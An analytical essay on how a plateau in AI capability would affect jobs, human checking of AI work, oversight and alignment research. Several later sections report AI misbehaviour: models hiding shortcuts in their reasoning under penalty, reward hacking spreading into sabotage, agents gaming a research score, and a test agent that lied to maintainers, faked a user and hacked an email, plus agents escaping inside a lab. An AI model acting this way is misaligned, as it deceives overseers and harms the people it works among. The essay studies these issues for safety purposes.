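Workers' share of the gains also depends on how easily their employer could replace them. In *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (2019), Leduc and Liu model firms that can fill a vacancy with either a person or a machine. In their model, the threat of automation holds down wages even when firms don't automate. Firms also seem to decide which work to automate based partly on pay. Research co-written by Acemoglu and described in MIT's *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages* finds that American firms have often automated the work of people who earned more than others with similar qualifications, which saved on wages but did little for productivity.

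What employers expect from AI therefore matters as well as what it can do, and the four scenarios differ in both:

| Scenario | Wages | Entry-level work | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | Weak where AI only just beats people on cost; better as new tasks develop | Keeps shrinking while AI spreads, then may recover | Recovers for experienced staff once employers stop expecting AI to replace them |
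| Slowdown | As in a stall, but AI slowly reaches more tasks | Schools and firms have time to redesign it | Depends on how cheap and widespread AI is, as in the British pair |
| Human-directed automation | High for people who direct AI; for others, depends on demand | Shrinks fastest, because AI does most of the execution | Strong for a few people, until the next model can do their work |
| Deliberate limit | Higher where the law requires a person | Depends on whether the rules require trained people | Strong for as long as employers believe the limit will hold |

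A stall is the best of these scenarios for someone choosing a career, because a person who learns a task AI can't do will probably still have that work in ten years. Even so, hiring could stay weak for years after the models stopped improving, because firms would still be working out how to use the AI they already had.

Human-directed automation has the widest range of outcomes. If a company of 100 people could do the work of 100,000, customers would have to buy a thousand times as much of its product to keep all 100,000 employed. Almost no product has that much demand, so most people would need jobs at other companies, jobs checking AI, or jobs nobody has thought of yet. The economy could grow enormously while many of them had little power to demand a share of the gains.

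If AI autonomy is deliberately limited, the effect on jobs and wages depends most on how the law is worded. A rule that a person must approve each decision gives that person some of the bargaining power of a licensed professional, but one employee could approve thousands of decisions a day. Requiring that the person be able to understand and challenge the decision would protect many more jobs and give firms a reason to keep training junior staff.

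## The work of checking what AI does

Checking AI's work could take more human time during a plateau than it did when AI was worse. People give a weak tool little to do, so there is little to check, and if a system were fully reliable they could use its work without checking it. During a plateau, AI may spend years between these two points, doing most of the work but still making mistakes that somebody has to catch.

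### When delegating saves time

Suppose a task takes a person *h* hours, an AI system gets it right with probability *p*, and checking the result takes *v* hours. If the result is wrong, the person does the task from scratch. Delegating then takes an average of *v* + (1 − *p*) × *h* hours of human time, which is less than *h* whenever

*v* < *p* × *h*

If a person delegates an eight-hour task to an AI system and has to do the whole task themselves when the system fails, a system that succeeds half the time saves time on average if checking its work takes less than four hours. With a 95% success rate, checking can take up to 7.6 hours. If checking takes one hour, the person works an average of five hours at a 50% success rate and 1.4 hours at 95%. Checking is a fifth of the person's work at 50% and about 70% at 95%.

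This rule assumes that the check catches every error. Suppose instead that it misses a fifth of them, and that each missed error takes 40 hours to fix later.

| Average hours for an eight-hour task, with a one-hour check | AI succeeds 50% of the time | AI succeeds 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The check catches every error | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| The check misses a fifth of errors, not counting later repairs | 4.2 | 1.3 |
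| The check misses a fifth of errors, counting later repairs | 8.2 | 1.7 |

The figures in the second row are lower than those in the first because people don't redo work they wrongly believe is right. A manager who timed only the task would conclude that worse checking had made the team faster. Once the time spent on later repairs is included, delegating to the 50% system takes longer than doing the task by hand.

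*GDPval* (2025), the paper on OpenAI's test of professional tasks, uses the same formula but adds the time the AI takes. The tasks took people an average of 404 minutes to do and 109 minutes to review, so delegating them saves time only if the AI succeeds on more than about 27%. GPT-4o beat the human professional in 12.5% of comparisons and would have slowed people down. GPT-5 won 39% and would have made them 1.12 times as fast. According to *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), even a perfect model would make them only 3.6 times as fast unless reviewing got quicker. The results for GPT-4o and GPT-5 somewhat understate the models' usefulness, since much of the work that lost was good enough to use.

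Better AI doesn't necessarily reduce mistakes in the finished work. Lijo models a worker who takes five minutes on average to find an error and ten to fix it, and who loses ten hours if an error is missed. This worker should check whenever the AI is wrong more than 0.85% of the time. Above that rate, a worker who knows the AI's error rate checks less as the AI improves, so the work gets faster but no more accurate until the AI is good enough that checking isn't worthwhile.

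To be 95% confident that the AI has become that good, with an error rate below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 drafts in a row and find no errors. In Lijo's model, it is better to be too suspicious of the AI than too trusting. A worker who thinks the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does can lose 33.5 minutes per task, including later repairs, compared with seven minutes for one who thinks it makes ten times as many.

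### Bainbridge's ironies

People also get worse at checking when they have little else to do. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including the rare emergencies that the machine can't handle. Bainbridge called these remaining jobs "an arbitrary collection of tasks" (quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic don't you think*, 2018).

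The operator therefore has to handle the hardest cases with little practice. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who spends years watching a machine can end up performing like an inexperienced one. Attention fades much faster. In experiments on radar watch-keeping in the 1940s, people began to miss more signals within about half an hour when little was happening. Operators may therefore need more training when an automatic system works well than when it works badly.

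Some of this is now happening to programmers. Anthropic quotes an employee who describes days when everything breaks for no apparent reason and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

Supervised driving has tested the argument on public roads. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the person employed to supervise the car had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. Ordinary drivers have the same difficulty. The American road safety regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which closed in 2024, found 59 crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds beforehand, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. These crashes show that people can fail at supervision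 even when their own lives depend on it. They don't prove that supervised driving is more dangerous than ordinary driving, because crash records leave out the times when drivers stepped in and prevented a crash.

### Lost skill and misplaced trust in medicine

Colonoscopy is a good setting for studying whether doctors lose skill after using AI, because the same doctors work both with and without AI that points out polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of such a loss. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before they began using AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. A change in the mix of patients could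 explain some of the fall.

A more recent Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after using AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Inexperienced doctors did better with AI, but the improvement didn't clearly last after they stopped using it.

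These results conflict less than they seem to. In the Polish study, after adjusting for other differences, the odds of finding a growth after exposure to AI were 0.69 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegians, the figure was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). A modest loss of skill would fit both results, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The AI also hadn't improved the experienced Norwegians' results while they used it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

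*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI did better later, but the study included only six doctors.

The evidence that people trust bad advice is stronger. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists fell from 82% of scans rated correctly when the suggested rating was right to 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80% to 20%.

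Business consultants made a similar mistake in an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Lijo describes. The task was chosen to be just beyond what the AI did well. Consultants with AI were faster than those without it, but 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. Lijo points out that they may have thought careful checking wasn't worth the effort, since little was at stake in an experiment, rather than trusted the AI too much.

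### What happened to code review

Programmers normally submit each change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before the change is added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 to double output with AI. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The study attributes a roughly 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI, but could not determine how much of the rest also came from AI.

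The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Automated reviewers took up much of the extra load:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. The total number of pull requests also about tripled, so the number without human review grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

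Quality apparently held up. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, and developers weren't noticeably more likely to fix a bug soon after merging AI-written code. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but reverts capture only mistakes that somebody noticed soon enough to undo. He and colleagues warn that reverts miss outages, hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Mistakes in code that nobody understands may also take longer to notice.

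Other software projects show the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations, many of them AI developers. Humans typically reviewed AI-assisted changes about 8 percentage points less often than other changes. Reviewers were also paying less attention to all changes. By June 2026, the number of comments they wrote per thousand lines was 36% of the early 2024 rate for all code on AI-assisted changes, and 46% of that rate on changes with no sign of AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people had written with AI closed without any explicit review. Among these AI-assisted pull requests, those from people with little stake in the project were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. Outsiders' changes should get more scrutiny, because outsiders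 know less about what their changes might break.

### AI that checks AI

Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and a Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code, it found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third would have been a real improvement. But the test doesn't show how many bugs people catch that Claude would miss, so it supports using AI as an extra reviewer much more than as the only one.

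An AI reviewer can also make more work for people. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot Reviewer. After adoption, maintainers, the people responsible for accepting changes, reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. People submitted more changes at first, perhaps because they expected quick feedback, and bots submitted more and larger ones.

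AI reviewers may share the blind spots of the AI they check. Suppose an AI writer makes 1,000 errors and each AI reviewer catches 70% of those it sees. One reviewer leaves 300 errors, and three leave 27 if their mistakes are independent. But if the writer and reviewers are copies of one model, and 100 of the errors come from a misunderstanding they all share, three reviewers leave about 124 errors and a hundred reviewers still leave 100. Models from different companies probably share fewer misunderstandings than copies of one model, though they learn from much of the same text. Tests and formal proofs are more independent, as long as someone has made sure they check the right thing.

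AI reviewers can also check too little when they are told that a writer rarely makes mistakes. Lijo had one AI check another's business briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. In the comparison condition, the instructions gave the writer's true error rate, and the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When the instructions gave a tenth of that rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. A company that tells its AI reviewer that the AI writer is excellent may get the same careless review it would get from a person. This was a small test of one model, but companies could easily repeat it with their own reviewers.

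AI checking reduces how much people have to read, but people are still needed. They could spend less time on individual outputs and more time testing whether the AI reviewers miss anything, for example by planting known errors and counting how many get through.

### Human oversight in a safety case

AI companies also rely on human oversight in their safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. It argued in part that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe damage, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to do such damage.

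For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in this argument. They found that ordinary oversight often fails even when a system isn't trying to evade it. In 2012, faulty code installed by the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. That is about 1,500 orders a second, too fast for anyone to review.

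AI systems are also harder to oversee than employees. They can act faster, and they can produce more than anyone could realistically read. Thousands of copies of one model can make the same mistake at once, which thousands of employees would seldom do. People might also struggle to follow the work of a system that is better than they are at programming or hacking.

Alert fatigue is another weakness. Reviewers who find that almost every alarm is false will soon stop reading them carefully. Suppose an automatic monitor checks 100,000 AI actions a day, five of which are dangerous, and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. Even if it catches all five, only about one alarm in 200 is real, and spending five minutes on each alarm would take more than 80 hours of human work a day.

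Commercial pressure also works against oversight. Barrett and colleagues expect companies to loosen permissions to work faster, and people to become less vigilant as they get used to the AI. Models can also mislead reviewers. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection in 35–56% of cases. If AI systems help write the monitors and logs that track later systems, that oversight may not be trustworthy.

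Barrett and colleagues set out to find flaws in the argument and had little contact with DeepMind, which may well have better oversight than its paper describes. They criticize the paper for assuming that the oversight works without specifying who reviews what, how quickly reviewers can step in, or who can shut the system down, but they don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

### Oversight in the four scenarios

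A stall is the easiest of the four scenarios for overseers, because people can learn a fixed system's faults. An office that checked five drafts a day would need about 70 working days to reach the 352 clean drafts in Lijo's example. That result would be out of date almost as soon as it was ready if a new model arrived every few months, but in a stall it stays useful for as long as the work doesn't change. Hospitals could learn which scans a system misreads, and insurers could build records of what goes wrong. The dangers of a long stall are complacency and a shortage of people who have learned to do the work themselves.

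In a slowdown, new models arrive with new faults, but institutions have longer to find them.

Human-directed automation leaves reviewers the least time for each piece of work. If output doubled every year and the number of reviewers grew by 10%, an hour of review time per piece would shrink to about five and a half minutes after four years. In a company where 100 people do the work of 100,000, each person would have 2.4 minutes a week to check what a full-time employee used to produce in a week. They would have to sample the work, rely on AI reviewers, or check only the decisions that could do serious damage. Sampling works well for frequent small errors but poorly for rare disasters, since a 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing any one mistake.

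Where AI's autonomy is deliberately limited, a law requiring a human reviewer would do more if it also capped how many decisions one person may approve in a day, as existing rules cap the hours of pilots and lorry drivers. The amount of checking needed varies widely. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. One of them works on driver-assistance systems and aims for one failure in 100 million hours. Bosch and colleagues suggest that organisations match the authority they give AI to the checks they can carry out. That would mean holding back some capable systems until somebody can supervise them.

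### Who pays, and who is liable

The person who decides how carefully to check AI's work often doesn't suffer the consequences of a mistake. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose whether to use AI and how carefully to check it, while their employer has its own stake in the result. In the model, workers' rational choices can leave the employer worse off than before it had AI. Small differences in how good workers are at checking can also determine whether they review the work carefully or not at all.

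The eight-hour task shows how this happens. With the 95% system, the firm spends an average of two hours on later repairs if the worker skips the check and 1.7 hours in total if the worker does it, so the firm is better off with the check. But if a missed error causes the worker only the equivalent of two hours of trouble, skipping the check means an average of six minutes of trouble for that worker, while checking takes more than an hour. Employers can give workers a reason to check by paying for review time and counting careful reviews as output, but rewarding workers for the number of changes they merge encourages them to skip checks.

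Some of the burden falls on people outside the firm. Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, review code that strangers produced with AI in minutes. Customers and patients suffer from errors that nobody caught. Unless they are liable for errors or charged for review, people who generate work with AI have little reason to limit how much they send.

Liability can fall on the human supervisor even when supervision was unlikely to work. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. If the law holds the supervisor liable, a company might keep one human approver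 mainly to have someone to blame.

Making companies liable would give them more reason to pay for oversight that works. The firm that uses an AI system knows what a mistake would cost and decides how much time its reviewers get. The developer knows more about the system's faults and can fix them for every customer at once, so there is a good case for making both responsible. The European Union's revised product liability directive, adopted in 2024, goes some way towards this by treating software as a product. People injured by defective software can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, though, so a business that loses money on an AI's bad advice would still have to rely on its contract with the developer.

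## What alignment research done today would be worth

Alignment research tries to prevent AI systems' mistakes, rather than catch them afterwards as checking does, by getting the systems to pursue the aims their developers and users intend and by detecting when they don't. A plateau would change the value of this research, because people would use the same kinds of system for longer and the most dangerous systems would arrive later, if at all.

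Some alignment researchers train models to behave as intended, for example by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Others study models' internal workings (interpretability) or test models for dangerous behaviour. A smaller group develops theory about systems far more capable than any that exist. The table compares the value of each kind of work if AI stops short of full autonomy with its value if full autonomy arrives within a couple of years.

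| Research | Stall | Slowdown | Human-directed automation | Deliberate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to behave as intended | Gains: a fix stays in use for years | Gains: developers can fix more of a model's faults before replacing it | Mixed: faults spread further because AI does more of the work, but fixes expire quickly | Gains: regulators may require it before they raise the limit |
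| Reading internal workings | Gains most: slow research can catch up with a model that doesn't change | Gains: researchers get longer with each model | Little change: new models keep outrunning the tools | Gains: it could help show that a more autonomous system is safe |
| Testing for dangerous behaviour | Gains at first, then loses once testers have found most of the faults | Gains: results stay valid for longer | Gains: each new model needs new tests, and people have little time to check its work | Gains most: nobody can enforce a limit without tests |
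| Theory about far more capable systems | Loses urgency, unless a new idea could end the stall suddenly | Loses urgency, but has time to mature | Little change: full autonomy could follow with little warning | Gains: it has time to mature before somebody breaks or lifts the limit |

Open-weight models are an exception across the first row. Users can remove their safety training, so better training does little to stop people who want them to misbehave.

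### Why results would last longer

Suppose a team needs a year to understand a model well. If the developer replaces the model after 18 months, the team's findings about that model are useful for six months. If the model stays in use for six years, the findings are useful for five years, ten times as long.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the training of models on human ratings, thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for only the next few generations of models (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). That might mean a year or two if a new generation arrives every few months. In a stall there is no next generation, so the same fixes could keep working for as long as the stall lasted.

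Testing would also become more reliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. If a model stayed in use for years, testers could compare its test results with records of how it behaved after release, and correct the tests.

A finding in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, shows which results would benefit. In a small training run, Google accidentally exposed the model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the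 reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

If the signs of cheating tracked the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Those the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had more than halved when it had grown. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

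The percentages describe one small run, so they would be a poor guide to next year's model. The lesson that models learn concealment from such penalties has lasted much better. OpenAI researchers had reported a similar effect in March 2025, many models earlier. Black and colleagues at AISI (2026) found a related effect in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, using a different penalty that discouraged models from drifting far from their original behaviour. Their models learned to cheat while pretending, in their written reasoning, to solve the problem honestly.

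A plateau would raise the value of detailed measurements more than that of general lessons, because general lessons already outlast individual models. If progress stalled, a developer could measure how often its main model hides the shortcuts it takes and rely on the result for years. Both kinds of result depend on models continuing to reason in words that people can read.

### Whether the danger waits for full autonomy

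If the main danger comes from AI that no longer needs people, a plateau postpones it. Some alignment research could then wait until researchers can study systems closer to the dangerous kind, and might be better as a result.

Christiano's recent warnings are mostly about the danger that a plateau would postpone. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano puts the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and safety committee, but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

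Christiano argues for something close to a deliberate limit, in which AI companies stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. He expects that to take at least months, possibly six to twelve. He says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. If the companies later slowed down for safety, a rival could steal that work and race ahead. Christiano admits that few people share his view.

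But AI can escape its overseers' control long before it can operate without them. Field describes an example Christiano gave from a test by AISI this year. A Claude agent working on a challenge posted malicious code on GitHub. Human maintainers were an obstacle, so it lied to them, invented a second user to support its request, and hacked a maintainer's email. The agent chose these methods without anyone's approval, but a person had set the challenge, so it was not choosing its own goals in the sense that full autonomy requires.

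Larger incidents occurred over the summer. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recount that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Yudkowsky and Soares are hardly neutral, having written a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but OpenAI has acknowledged the hacking. The Government Office for Science also lists AI operating outside human control among the risks that could cause significant harm even if capabilities do not improve dramatically.

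A plateau limits how bad such a loss of control could get. By Cotra's measure, AI production would stop if people left it, so an AI system that got rid of people would eventually run out of working chips and electricity. This offers some protection against extinction, but much less against an AI system that keeps itself running by deceiving, paying or threatening people.

People could also lose control without any AI system breaking the rules. In "gradual disempowerment", institutions hand over one decision after another because AI makes them better or more cheaply, until people can no longer take them back. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (October 2026) reports that researchers want preparations to start now. Human-directed automation would leave plenty of time for this to happen, especially if people use their final say less and less, as in Britain's "Transformation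 Economy". Most alignment research would do little to stop it, because every model involved might be doing exactly what its users asked.

### If the next system is a different kind

If a stall ends because somebody invents a new kind of AI, alignment research on language models might be of little use. Leicht warned in 2024 that interpretability and training on human feedback might not transfer easily to a different approach.

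The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *My AGI safety research* (2026) that human intelligence comes mainly from one large learning algorithm centred on the brain's cortex, and that this algorithm is different from language models and more powerful. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he predicts that superintelligence will come from AI that learns in a similar way. He estimates that probably more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. If he is right, most of the field is studying systems that won't lead to it.

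In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes also expects the new kind of AI to scheme against people and to be "not even 'slightly nice'" unless somebody makes a conceptual breakthrough first. If he is right, theory is the most valuable work to do during a plateau, and tests showing that language models behave well could be falsely reassuring.

Byrnes now regrets using the word "plateau" in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. He points out that a chess engine would level off at 50% on a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, however good it became at chess. Language models could likewise keep improving at what they do well and never acquire what they lack. His argument therefore applies to human-directed automation as much as to a stall.

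The blogger Scott Alexander expects more to carry over. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) arranges AI's main discoveries as a family tree and considers how recent a common ancestor language models would share with a more general AI. Alexander thinks such an AI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. The same tree gives a rough idea of which alignment methods would survive:

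| Most recent discovery that the new system shares with today's models | Methods that would probably still work |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning (2024) | Nearly all, including monitoring what a model writes before it acts |
| Training on human ratings (2022) | Most training and testing methods, but not monitoring of written reasoning |
| The transformer (2017) | Tools for reading transformers, and some training methods |
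| Deep learning (about 2010) | General techniques for finding concepts inside a network, and tests of behaviour |
| Neural networks (1950s) | Mainly tests of behaviour |

Alexander's prediction puts the new system in the bottom two rows or higher. Byrnes could accept that the new system will be a neural network and still think most of today's alignment methods will fail on it.

A reply to *Foom & Doom 1* gives a better reason for optimism. Its writer expects weak versions of any new approach to appear first, perhaps combined with language models. Researchers could then find out which current methods carry over while the new systems were still manageable. How much present work is worth in a stall depends heavily on whether they get that chance and how long it lasts. Two years with weak versions might be enough to adapt the work, but two weeks would not.

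Results already carry over unevenly between language models. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on its coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users. According to *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, giving more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable there. When Black and colleagues repeated the experiment on four open transformer models, the models consistently learned to cheat but only sometimes misbehaved more widely. A brain-like system would differ from these models far more than they differ from one another.

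### Having AI do the research

AI companies hope that AI will do much of the alignment research. In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to build an automated alignment researcher and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, but disbanded the team within a year. Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, and Patel describes the remaining plan as having AI systems find the solution during the intelligence explosion.

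In April 2026 Anthropic published the best test so far. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that resembles people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. The score is the share of the performance gap that the stronger model recovers:

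score = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

Here *W* is the weak model's accuracy, *S* is the strong model's accuracy when trained on the weak model's labels, and *C* is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If *W* were 60% and *C* were 80%, a score of 0.23 would mean that *S* was 64.6%, and a score of 0.97 would mean that it was 79.4%.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents because they worked a combined 800 hours, roughly seven times what two people would work in seven eight-hour days, and were free to invent methods. However, it is easy to give agents more time at $22 an hour.

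The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers as often as they liked, so some changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On a coding task, where the models were supposed to judge whether programs worked, agents ran the programs instead. According to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries.

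The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which it had not been developed for. Their second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The company's summary calls that method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. Anthropic tried only one idea and used a simple scoring method, so the result is weak evidence that the agents' methods can't work on large models.

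People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving towards designing good evaluations. In November, METR's researchers found no AI-designed evaluation useful, so if AI progress stalled now, people would still have to design the evaluations, which is the hardest part of the work.

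A stall would end the hope that a much better AI will solve alignment, but it would remove the immediate need to control superintelligence. The agents would still be valuable assistants. At $22 an hour, $1 million pays for about 45,000 hours, or 23 years of full-time work. In a slowdown, the original plan might work better than it would today, because people could check each generation's research before trusting the next with harder problems. They would need to check for sabotage as well as mistakes, because Anthropic has found cases in which models secretly undermined AI research when they objected to the experiment.

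People could try to limit AI to a level where it is good at alignment research but not yet too dangerous, though nobody knows whether such a level exists.

### Money, credibility and an abrupt restart

A plateau caused by a funding crash would threaten alignment research, because much of its money comes from AI companies and a few rich donors. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, a fund that had planned to give away at least $100 million that year, with AI safety among its priorities, disappeared within days. AI companies short of cash might also cut their safety research.

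Once open-weight models catch up during a stall, a university can study the internal workings of a model as good as any in the world without asking a company for access. After a crash, chips would also be cheap to rent and experienced engineers easier to hire. Independent research might suffer less than the companies' own research if its donors didn't lose their money in the crash.

Credibility could be harder to recover. Leicht argues that policymakers who come to see earlier warnings as false alarms may stop trusting the people who gave them. Industry might also press governments to remove safety rules to restart progress.

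Some forecasts, such as a confident prediction of full autonomy in 2027, would deserve to lose credibility. But a year without a takeover is 90% likely if Christiano's 10% risk estimate is right, and 99% likely if the true risk is 1%. An uneventful year is therefore almost no evidence for 1% over 10%, though many people would treat it as refuting the higher figure. Leicht advises advocates to say in advance that progress might pause.

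Complacency would be most dangerous if progress then resumed abruptly. Leicht thinks this might happen once somebody found a way to make better use of the accumulated computing power, which he calls an "overhang". If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 2.3-fold a year, it would be 64 times as large after five years. Leicht adds that companies would already have built AI into their work, so they could adopt the new systems before anyone had discovered their faults. Early language models also had many faults, but they did little damage because hardly anyone depended on them.

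The size of the overhang depends on what caused the plateau. If progress stalled for lack of an idea, chips would accumulate as long as existing AI kept earning enough to pay for them. A chip shortage would leave little unused, and a funding crash would slow the building of new data centres. A deliberate limit could produce the largest overhang unless it also covered research and hardware, because unused ideas would accumulate along with the chips.

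People who still welcome a plateau reply that alignment research is shorter of time than of anything else. Money can pay for many experiments at once, but it can't speed up a series in which each experiment depends on the last. If each experiment takes three months, researchers can run eight in a row in two years and forty in ten. Training new researchers and passing laws also take years. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, but says one would give governments and societies more time to adapt than the other futures the company considers.

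The reply is persuasive for work that has to be done in sequence, such as interpretability and theory. But a stall also gives more time to everyone else, including people looking for the idea that would end it. Alignment researchers would gain most from a deliberate limit that stopped capability research but not theirs. The two are hard to separate, because a better way to train a model to do what people want often makes it more useful too.
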